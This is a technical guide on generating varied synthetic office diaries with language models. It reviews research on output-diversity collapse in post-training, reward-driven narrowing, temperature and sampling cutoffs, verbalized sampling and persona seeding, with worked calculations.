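Researchers should also count two kinds of contradiction separately. Some are mistakes by the generator, such as a worker who is 34 in one entry and 41 a month later. Others are ordinary slips, common in real diaries, such as a worker writing that a meeting is on Tuesday when it is on Wednesday. A filter that removes every contradiction will remove these realistic slips along with the generator's mistakes. An NLI model can find candidates for both kinds, but the reader has to tell them apart.

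For conversations, the researcher should plot the distribution of turn lengths instead of reporting the average. Turns of 1, 2, 3, 14 and 40 words average 12 words, as do five turns of 12 words each, but the coefficient of variation is 1.2 for the first set and 0 for the second. The share of turns with three words or fewer is also worth reporting, since it is the clearest sign of a user who types only "no".

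## Choosing the model that writes the text

If a history does badly on these measures, the cause may be a bad plan or the wrong choice of model to write it. Most researchers use an assistant because assistants follow instructions. They could also use a base model, mix several models, or train a model on real records. Which of these helps depends partly on when in training a model loses variety, and researchers disagree about that.

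### What each stage of training removes

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually easy to study because its developers published the training data and the model at every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of it, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and programming to stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated the mean distance between the outputs' embeddings.

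The versions belong to three lineages with the same base model. The Think models, which reason in writing before they answer, began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million answers from two other models. The Instruct models, which answer directly, learned from a broader mixture that included answers from several versions of GPT. Both lineages then went through preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

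| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The 38% figure for Instruct is easy to misread because its fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%. The broader data restored some variety (a median of 40% of what Think had lost). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lineages to the data. That is plausible, but the lineages also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teacher models. Sixteen outputs from either finished model had an effective number of about 1.8, compared with about 3.4 for sixteen from the base model.

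In Olmo 3, wording grew more varied while meaning grew less varied. On story prompts, the Think model's score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in distinct phrases may only reflect that base models tend to repeat themselves within a text at low temperatures.

The fall was especially sharp on value-laden questions. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the distance fell by 78% in both lineages. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, it fell by 79% for Think and 67% for Instruct. Accuracy on TruthfulQA also went down slightly, from 10.0% to 8.6% and 8.1%, so the models were not simply dropping wrong answers. Embeddings can miss opposite opinions, so the NLI scores are a useful check. Think's answers on PRISM still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed,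 and Instruct's did the reverse. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions were different opinions or confusion.

If the same thing happens in generated diaries, twenty invented workers may have much the same attitude to rules, which would matter more in a study of values than if they were all called Elias.

Karouzos and colleagues report that making a reasoning model answer directly does not recover variety, and on contested questions it made almost no difference. Their detailed results are more mixed than this conclusion, though. On one set of summaries the distance doubled, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Summary quality dropped heavily without reasoning, so the extra variety may come largely from bad summaries.

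Diversity is hard to compare without considering quality, because some of the variety in a base model's outputs comes from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the loss in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. For stories, a model acting as judge chose the finished Think and Instruct models' outputs over the base model's more than 97% of the time. It chose the RL-Zero models' outputs only about half the time, because their rewards had not taught them anything about stories. So despite their 93%, the RL-Zero models are not a way to get good writing without losing variety.

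### Favourites that a base model already has

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training mainly exposes a narrowness the base model already had. They tested this by controlling what a model saw during supervised fine-tuning.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 950 general instructions with answers and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors were about the five test topics of time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of them, although none of the added metaphors suggested it.

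Further runs also included a single metaphor for each topic in the training data. When it used the model's most common image for the topic, that image's average share of the model's metaphors rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image still appeared in only 1% to 12% of them. When it compared the topic to food, such as time to a sandwich, the food never appeared, even though the model had been trained on the example about 14 times.

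The sandwich metaphor became a favourite of the fine-tuned model once the training set contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. This result does not quite support Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but cannot introduce one. A teacher model's pet phrase could easily make up as large a share of a real training set. The experiment also covers only one kind of writing, five topics and one small model, with far less data than developers use.

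Fortier and colleagues' tests on base models, which have had no fine-tuning, are more persuasive. The models produced varied metaphors for time, including a rubber band and a worm, when given a plain sentence to complete. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's metaphors used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. Some of the variety under the plain prompt came from messy sentences that the analysis program could not read properly. The base models may also have learned the assistant's habits from chatbot text in their pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

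The lighthouse stories have a less obvious origin. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's training data for the 11 words that keep appearing in generated stories. The name *Elias* occurred 4 times per million words in the fiction used for pretraining and 53 times in the stories used for post-training. The post-training rate is about 2% of the average rate in stories generated by four models, only one of which is an Olmo. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Frequency alone does not explain why models favour these words at any stage. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves lighthouse keepers as a safe choice, but they did not test this.

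### Why rewards concentrate the output

Human ratings may favour typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful, a pattern they call typicality bias. But clear writing is both more probable and more helpful, so the result may partly reflect a preference for clarity.

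To see what such a bias does, suppose the reward for an answer is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training usually maximizes this reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible result is then

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

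Suppose a base model ends 50% of diaries with a lesson and 30% with a plan, while the other 20% stop without either. Suppose also that all three endings are equally useful. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the shares and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so a slight preference for the usual ending raises its share from 50% to 78%. The effective number of endings falls from 2.6 to 1.6.

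Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Those values do not apply to this calculation, because they come from per-token probabilities and the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. They are evidence that the bias exists, but not of how much a particular assistant's output has narrowed.

Rewards can also concentrate output without any typicality bias. If the base model gives diaries one of two endings equally often and one earns 0.1 more reward, training with a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.05 makes that ending e², or about 7.4, times as common as the other, so it appears in 88% of diaries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but doesn't remove. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed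 to Mode Collapse* adds that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the optimal result is itself concentrated, so better optimization would narrow the output further.

The mathematics describes where training would end if it continued to the optimum, but developers stop well before that. The variety of Olmo 3's Think model could therefore rise slightly during reinforcement learning, even though that training had no penalty. But on a set of school maths problems, where the reward applies directly, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct model.

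### Where the accounts conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply about the training data. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data would help much, while Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to use more teacher models. The evidence does not settle this, because Fortier's team added a few metaphors to a small dataset, while Karouzos's team compared datasets with millions of examples. Even Karouzos's team found that broader data had more effect on when diversity fell than on its final level.

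Researchers also disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference optimization reduced it, the opposite of the pattern in Olmo's Think models. The stage that reduces diversity most probably varies with the model family. Fortier and colleagues describe the changes after supervised fine-tuning as modest, but in the smaller Tülu 3 model they measured a rise in average similarity between responses from 0.706 to 0.802 during preference optimization. That reduces the distance between responses by a third. In an Olmo 3 model of about the same size, similarity rose only from 0.790 to 0.822.

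Much of the evidence is still compatible. A base model could have strong favourite phrases and still produce a wide range of text under ordinary prompts. Supervised fine-tuning would then keep it in the role of an assistant, where those favourites dominate, and add habits from the people or models that wrote the training examples. Training on rewards would narrow the remaining range further. No experiment has followed one favourite phrase through all of these stages, so this account remains a reconstruction.

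### Training a generator on real responses

If the problem is that generated text doesn't match real text, a researcher can train the generator on real text. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with four small assistants. They also worked out why an imperfectly trained model can be either too uniform or too varied.

Let p be the human shares of each kind of response, and let b be the model's average error in those shares over repeated training runs. The expected collision ratio is then

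E[R] = 1 + (variance + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ) / Σ pᵢ²

The variance measures how much the model's shares differ from one training run to the next. It can only raise the ratio, because each run overproduces different responses even if the average over runs is right. The squared errors can only raise it too. The last term raises the ratio if the model overstates responses that are common among people, and lowers it if the model overstates rare ones.

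Suppose 50% of human diaries end with a lesson, 30% end with a plan and 20% simply stop. This example ignores the variance. A model with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% overstates the most common ending. Its squared errors add up to 0.06 and the last term is 0.10, so the ratio is 1 + 0.16/0.38, or 1.42. A model with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% overstates the rarest ending. Its squared errors add up to 0.02 and the last term is −0.06, so the ratio is 0.89, which means its endings are more varied than those of the human diaries even though its shares are wrong.

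For the experiments, Skobelev and colleagues used answers to the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, along with programs people had submitted to coding contests. Each survey prompt described a demographic group, and the model chose one of the listed answers. The table gives the median collision ratio before and after training on all the available data.

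| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

The survey answers themselves also moved much closer to the human ones. The ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 when the comparison used only people whose answers were not used in training. The results for programs are weaker because they leave out any output that was not valid code, which made up 86.5% of Qwen3.5 4B's output before training.

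Training on a small set of answers can make a model's match to people worse. Qwen3.5 2B started almost exactly at the human level on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose to 2.22 with some of the smaller training sets before coming back down. With more than about 3,000 answers, all twelve combinations of model and survey were within 10% of the human level.

The figure of 3,000 does not carry over to diaries, because a diary entry is several hundred tokens long and can go wrong in many more ways than a survey answer, which is a single letter. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the model's collision probability differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. The divergence adds up over the tokens of a text, so an entry of 500 tokens with a divergence of only 0.01 per token has a total of 5. The square root of 5 is about 2.2, and since two probabilities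 can never differ by more than 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Training on real diaries may still work well, but the researcher has to measure the result.

### The choices and what they cost

An assistant is the easiest generator to use because it follows a plan, stays consistent about the worker's job and writes clean prose. It is probably good enough for parts of a history whose content the researcher fixes in advance, such as error messages or calendar entries. It is a poor choice for writing twenty workers' opinions, because answers to contested questions narrowed so much in Olmo 3.

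A base model writes more varied text than an assistant, but more of it is unusable. The highest rate of unusable text that Qiu and colleagues found was 24%. At that rate, a history of 20 entries has a 0.4% chance of containing no bad ones, so the researcher should check each entry before the model writes the next. The prompt should also look like a diary rather than a request to a chatbot. Real entries make good examples for the model to continue, preferably unremarkable or odd ones. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama's base model three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of its metaphors for time used a river, compared with 27% when the three examples were less conventional. A base model may also be a weaker writer, because many of the strongest models are available only as assistants.

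Mixing generators helps only as far as their favourites differ. If k generators each write an equal share of the diaries,

C(mixture) = C(within) / k + (1 − 1/k) × C(between)

where C(within) is the chance that two diaries from one generator share a theme, and C(between) is the same chance for two diaries from different generators. Suppose C(within) is 0.66, as in the twenty diaries. With four generators that have no themes in common, the effective number rises from 1.5 to 6.1. If all four favour the late delivery and C(between) is 0.60, it rises only to 1.6. The base models tested by Fortier and colleagues all preferred a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language, so different developers are no guarantee of different ideas. Every generator should also write the same share of the neutral histories as of the others, or a difference between the groups of agents may come from the writing.

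A model trained on real records has the best chance of matching them, but it takes the most work. The researcher needs permission to use private diaries, has to check that the model does not reproduce them, and must set some aside to compare with the generated text. A few dozen diaries are better used as examples in a base model's prompt, because training on so few could make the model's output more uniform.

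A small trial is usually enough to choose a model. Each candidate writes ten entries for each of the same twenty prompts, and a reader who does not know which model wrote them rejects the unusable ones. The researcher then calculates the collision ratio from the remaining entries and reports it with the rejection rate. The best candidate is the one whose ratio is closest to 1, provided its rejection rate is acceptable. A ratio well below 1 is a reason to reread the entries, because a model can produce a low ratio by describing days that are implausible for an office worker.

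## Setting the temperature and wording the request

After choosing a generator, a researcher can change the temperature and the wording of the request without training the model. Most people try the temperature first because it is a single number. Raising it often adds less variety than they hope for, and the temperature formula shows why.

### What temperature does to the probabilities

If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the software draws that token with probability

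pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

Suppose the next word in a diary is "delivery" with probability 0.90, "printer" with 0.07 and "meeting" with 0.03. At a temperature of 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the software takes the square roots (0.949, 0.265 and 0.173) and divides each by their sum, 1.386. The new probabilities are about 0.68, 0.19 and 0.12. The effective number of words, measured by the inverse Simpson index, rises from 1.2 to 1.9.

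Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely, because a real vocabulary has many thousands of other tokens, most of which would make no sense here. Suppose 1,000 nonsense tokens equally share a combined probability of 0.1%, or one in a million each. A temperature of 2 weights each token by the square root of its probability, so each nonsense token has a weight of one thousandth. Together their weights add up to 1, compared with about 1.386 for the three sensible words, so the nonsense tokens hold about 42% of the probability.

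At a milder temperature of 1.2, the nonsense tokens have a combined probability of only 0.9%, but the risk accumulates over an entry. If every token in a 300-token entry carried that risk, only 6% of entries would contain no nonsense, compared with 74% at a temperature of 1. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real text has many points where the next token is nearly certain.

### Why a cutoff does not solve the problem

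The usual remedy is to discard improbable tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, top-p keeps the most probable ones up to a fixed total probability, and min-p keeps those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. In the example, keeping three tokens would remove all the nonsense at any temperature, because the sensible words rank above the nonsense and the researcher knows that there are three of them.

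Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, show that real models often fail to meet these conditions. In one test, a story began with "In", and the researchers forced a Qwen model to continue it with each of many candidate tokens in turn. The model then completed each story with its most probable tokens, and a judge model scored the result out of 10. The top-ranked token produced "In 2045", and its story scored 10. The 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", and its story scored 7. But the 35,007th led to a good story set in Darth Vader's castle, and the 42,273rd, which produced "In cartoons", led to a story that also scored 10. A cutoff that keeps the Darth Vader token also keeps "Ineeded" and thousands of other tokens, many of them bad.

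The judge agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, so some of this mixing of good and bad tokens comes from the judge's mistakes. An unusual opening also does not guarantee an unusual story. Two of the eleven stories printed in the paper have a character called Elara.

Even when the valid tokens rank first, the standard rules (top-k, top-p and min-p) may cut off the list of tokens in the wrong place. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, a cutoff that kept exactly the valid tokens at each step reached full validity and full variety. The standard rules did not, because the number of valid tokens changes from step to step and none of these rules can set its cutoff by that number.

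To measure how much variety the rules lose, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a filter that allowed only tokens already judged valid, and applied it to the first two tokens of each response. Among settings that kept at least 80% of responses valid, the mean embedding distance between responses was 0.40 with this filter, 0.33 with the best top-k setting, 0.29 with min-p, and 0.25 with top-p or no cutoff. The spread around each average was between 0.11 and 0.15, so the ranking is uncertain. The filter is impractical for writing diaries because it requires completing and judging many candidates for every token.

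Losses from cutoffs multiply over a long text. Suppose that at 50 points in a diary, any cutoff that keeps the risk of an invalid token to 1% also discards at least 10% of the valid continuations. If the researcher wants 90% of diaries to be valid, the cutoff can exceed the 1% risk at no more than 10 points, because 0.99^11 is already below 0.9. At the other 40 points it discards at least 10% each time, which leaves

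0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5% of the valid diaries within reach. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove the general form of this result. They also prove that temperature without a cutoff has a similar cost if probabilities fall geometrically from one rank to the next. Near-perfect validity then leaves at most about half of the possible variety at each point with a real choice, and so about a thousandth after ten such points.

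These theorems assume that the difficult points exist. The trade-off got worse with each step, but the measurements covered only three consecutive tokens, so nobody has measured the loss over a whole diary.

### Temperature cannot correct the model's preferences

Temperature has a further limit, which is easiest to see when it acts on whole outputs, such as the possible endings of a diary. Skobelev and colleagues prove that it preserves their order:

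log(p_T(a) / p_T(b)) = (1/T) × log(p(a) / p(b))

An ending that is 25 times as common as another at a temperature of 1 is 5 times as common at a temperature of 2, and it remains more common at every temperature. Raising the temperature also cannot increase the effective number of endings beyond the number the model could already produce.

In their example, a model produces six outcomes with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, while the target is 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%. The target has an effective number of 4. At a temperature of about 1.5, so does the model, but its probabilities are roughly 39%, 24%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 5%. If these were diary endings, the collision ratio would be 1, but the sixth ending would appear in 5% of the diaries instead of the target's 30%.

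The theorem does not hold exactly for ordinary sampling, which applies the temperature to each token. Changing the temperature keeps the possible tokens at each step in the same order of probability, but it can change the order of whole texts. Suppose a model starts a diary with one of two openings. The first has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to the same diary. The second has a probability of 0.60 and leads to one of two diaries, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. At a temperature of 1, the most common diary is the likelier of those two, with an overall probability of 0.42. At a temperature of 2, its probability falls to 0.33, while that of the diary with the first opening rises to 0.45. This change is unrelated to how people write, so it could as easily make the match worse as better.

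A model gives every token some probability, so in principle it can produce almost any text. But an ending with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has at most a 0.2% chance of appearing even once in 200 entries.

### Tests at different temperatures

Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on style in English or Czech. Runs of the same model at temperatures of 0 and 1 were often grouped together by style. There were exceptions, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode, which imitated English style very well at 1 and very badly at 0. The test compared the models' average style with that of human texts, so it could not show whether a higher temperature made repeated answers to one prompt more varied.

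Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measured how much of the range of human stories a model's stories cover. Raising the temperature improved coverage little or not at all before reducing it, and the results for programming problems were similar. Changing the training objective worked better, raising one small model's coverage from 8.9% to 12.6% while the share of plausible stories stayed at about 81%. They explain, much as in the nonsense example, that only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable at most points in a text.

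The best results on temperature come from d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026). In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off, eight times on each of 480 problems. Each problem had several correct solutions that a program can tell apart.

| Temperature | Correct responses | Problems solved at least once | Different correct solutions per problem |
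|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.15 |

Part of the increase comes from solving more problems. Among problems solved at least once, the average number of different solutions in eight attempts rose modestly, from 1.03 at a temperature of 0 to 1.28 at 1 and 1.44 at 2.

Other models responded differently. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave Grok 4.3 no clear gain in solutions and lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. Kimi K3's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, as most of its responses ran on until they hit the length limit. No temperature between 0.5 and 2 restored the variety that small models had lost in reinforcement learning. Asking more often did not help much either. On the hardest of three levels of puzzles similar to map colouring, 512 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol contained an average of only 1.7 different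 solutions.

Sometimes no available temperature is high enough to produce the requested mix of answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the model's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. At that ratio, a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

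### Asking for several answers at once

If the model gives the same answer every time, the researcher can ask for several different answers in one response. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute part of the narrowing to typicality bias, call their version verbalized sampling. Their prompt asks for a set of possible responses with a probability for each, and the researcher or a program then chooses among them.

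Jang and colleagues compared ten ways of wording a request on five tasks with known target shares. They measured error as total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, and some of these also warned the model about its bias, gave examples or told it to reason step by step. The average error for these eight was between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two prompts asked for a list of example answers or a table of probabilities, and both had an average error of 0.03.

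One of the eight failed prompts told the model to follow a sampling procedure that included drawing a random number. But the numbers the model picks are not random. When asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. An instruction such as "pick a random kind of day" in a diary prompt will probably fail for the same reason.

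The tasks behind the 0.03 figure stated the target shares, so the model may have done little more than repeat them. A test on 100 questions from American opinion surveys is more informative. GPT-4o's average error against the real results was 0.46 when it answered as 100 different invented respondents, and 0.22 when it estimated the shares of the whole population in a single response. Verbalized sampling did about as well as the single-response estimate, as expected from such a similar prompt. Even on the 25 questions where the single-response estimates were worst, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the invented respondents.

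An ordinary program can use the estimated shares to draw as many individual answers as the researcher needs. If the model estimates that 15% of office diaries mention a broken machine, the program uses a real random number generator to decide which ones do. The variety then no longer depends on the model's own draws. The shares may still be wrong, as an error of 0.22 shows, so a researcher who has real diaries should calculate the shares from those instead.

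All of these tests used short answers. Jang and colleagues leave long-form text to future work, and verbalized sampling is awkward for whole diaries. Five entries written in one response are likely to be shorter than five written separately, and the probabilities the model gives them cannot be literal, because any particular 300-word text is extremely improbable. The method is better suited to one-line descriptions of a day, which the generator can later expand.

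Listing themes first is the simplest method of this kind. The researcher asks for forty kinds of working day in one response, removes near-duplicates, and has the generator write each entry from a different item. When the model writes the thirtieth item, the first twenty-nine are in its context, so it can avoid repetition more easily than in forty separate calls. A second request may well return much the same list, so one long list is probably better than several short ones. The list will also tend to leave out dull days, so the researcher has to ask for them explicitly.

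### Changing the wording, the instructions or the language

Changing the prompt from call to call can also spread the answers out. In the survey test with invented respondents, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description, which reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.36. In a closer analysis of 20 questions, these changes reduced the error by 0.112, while a temperature of 1.5 reduced it by 0.015. Changing spaces, punctuation and the opening words of the prompt had no effect.

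On open-ended survey questions, which have no options to reorder, paraphrasing the question multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average across four small models. Paraphrasing may help much less with diaries, because rewording made little difference to the longer responses in the *Artificial Hivemind* experiments.

Removing instructions from a prompt can increase diversity more than rewording it. Some of the algebra prompts in d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments included advice on the order of operations. Without that advice, sets of eight correct responses from GPT-5.6 Sol contained almost one more distinct solution on average. GPT-5.4 gained between 0.2 and 0.8 solutions, the result for Grok 4.3 was unclear, and small models trained with reinforcement learning did not improve. A diary prompt that says "for example, a late delivery" could narrow the results in the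 same way, so the researcher should try it without the example.

Standing instructions also affect style. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction to continue the text in the same style or the long set of instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, followed by a request to continue. In English, the long instructions changed the style considerably, and by a similar amount across most kinds of text. The resulting texts were among the worst imitations of human style. A researcher who generates diaries through a chatbot's ordinary website may be including such instructions without knowing it.

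In models that reason before answering, switching reasoning off can also change how diverse the responses are, but the effect is hard to predict. When d'Aliberti and colleagues did this, the chance that two correct responses differed rose from 15% to 36% for Grok 4.3 and fell from 23% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models also solved fewer problems without reasoning.

Some researchers have suggested prompting in several languages. A model could in principle plan a diary in Czech or French and then write it in English, but this is worth only a small trial. Planning in another language might help by bringing different associations to the plan. However, models also overuse certain choices in other languages, such as the name *Leo* in French stories. Quality may also suffer. Milička and colleagues found that models strayed much further from human style in Czech than in English, and some could not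 produce usable Czech at all. They tested the finished text, so their results do not show what happens when only the planning is in another language.

### From short answers to a whole history

Estimating shares, verbalized sampling and reordering options all work on answers of a few words. A whole history involves many choices of that size, such as the kind of day, how the entry ends, how long it is and whether anything goes wrong. The most promising approach is to have a program make these choices and the generator write only the prose, but no experiment described here has tested this on a long history.

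The generator does not have to obey perfectly for this to help. In the earlier example, the generator ended 70% of its diaries with a lesson, compared with 50% of human ones, and had a collision ratio of 1.42. Now suppose a program assigns the endings in the human proportions (50% lesson, 30% plan, 20% neither), but the generator ignores the instruction in one entry out of ten and writes a lesson anyway. The shares become 55%, 27% and 18%, so the ratio is

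R = (0.55² + 0.27² + 0.18²) / (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.408 / 0.38 ≈ 1.07

The program should draw episodes as well as single days, so that faults cluster as they do in a real office. For a printer fault, it can draw the starting day and how many days the fault lasts. Some draws should produce an ordinary day with the same task as the day before.

Even with the events drawn this way, the generator may give a minor fault a whole paragraph, so the plan should also set how much space each event gets. The generator will still overuse certain names and phrases, and the researcher has to look for them in the finished entries.

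Temperature is then a small adjustment to the prose. A reasonable starting point is 1. To test it, the researcher can generate fifty entries from the same plans at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, leaving top-p and the other cutoffs unchanged. A reader who does not know the settings rejects the broken entries, and the researcher compares the wording of the rest with that of real diaries. If a higher temperature leads to more rejected entries without making the wording closer to that of real diaries, there is no reason to use it. The entries have to be full length, because a setting that works for one sentence can fail over several hundred tokens.

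## Giving the model personas to write from

Even if a program decides what happens in each diary, the generator may still write them all in the same voice. The usual remedy is persona seeding, which gives the generator a description of a different person for each text. Personas can make generated text more varied, but they less reliably produce characters who think and act differently, which matters more in a study of values.

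### From a description to a diary

The researcher first draws persona descriptions from a collection, such as Tencent AI Lab's well-known PersonaHub, which *Polypersona* (2025) describes as a billion personas curated from web data. The researcher then gives the model one description per prompt, such as "You are a warehouse clerk who is new to the job", and asks for a diary entry. Finally, the researcher removes broken entries, near-duplicates and entries that contradict their descriptions.

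Variety can disappear at each step. The collection may contain many versions of the same few people. The generator may ignore most of a description, or take only job terms from it. The filter may discard unusual personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators removed 856 of 2,000 personas, including impossible ones such as a five-year-old accountant, but deliberately kept odd ones. One of the models then refused to play an accountant, partly on the grounds that a neurotic and disagreeable accountant was implausible.

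Personas also add variety only between writers. Giving each of twenty workers a different persona may help vary their diaries, but one worker's diary entries for twenty days all share a persona, so the variety among them has to come from the plan.

### More varied wording, similar content

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, first compared two collections of requests that a model had written on behalf of PersonaHub's personas with two collections written by humans. The model-written collections were less diverse on all five measures. Their compression ratios, for example, were 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written ones. The paper reports no correction for length in this comparison, so differences in length may explain some of the gap.

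They then had four models respond to 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, a detailed persona, or a short version of the detailed one. For example, "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" was shortened to "a PR manager". In some runs, they also capped each response at the length of the human response, rounded up to the nearest ten words. The table shows the results with this cap. Lower values mean more diversity on both measures.

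| Writer | Compression ratio: no persona | Short | Detailed | Self-repetition: no persona | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.52 | 2.48 | 2.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| People | 2.51 | – | – | 0.55 | – | – |

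Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas increase lexical diversity mainly in larger models and that fine detail in the personas adds little. The table clearly supports the second conclusion. It supports the first less clearly, because the compression ratio fell by similar small amounts in all four models. However, self-repetition rose in every Llama model but not in DeepSeek-V3, which is by far the largest model, with 685 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was also more varied than the human writers before it was given a persona.

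Personas hardly changed how similar the responses were in meaning for any model. When asked for day trips near San Francisco without a persona, Llama 70B recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away. It made the same recommendation as a PR manager and as a PR manager for influencers, changing only the framing.

However, the design may understate how much variety personas can add. Each score covered responses to 100 prompts on varied subjects, so personas had little room to make the responses more varied. They have more room when a researcher sends one diary prompt twenty times.

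### Why faithful personas become polarized

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a population of personas is as varied as a population of people. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation, politics and personality. The models completed a 44-item personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions per persona. The study compared the personality test results with those of 2,058 Americans.

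Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and three measures describe how the points are spread:

- Coverage is the share of people who have at least one generated persona nearby. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80.
- The Hopkins statistic measures clustering. It is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 when they form tight groups. People scored 0.57, and seven of the eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.91.
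- Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many independent ways neighbouring points differ. It was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for the same seven models.

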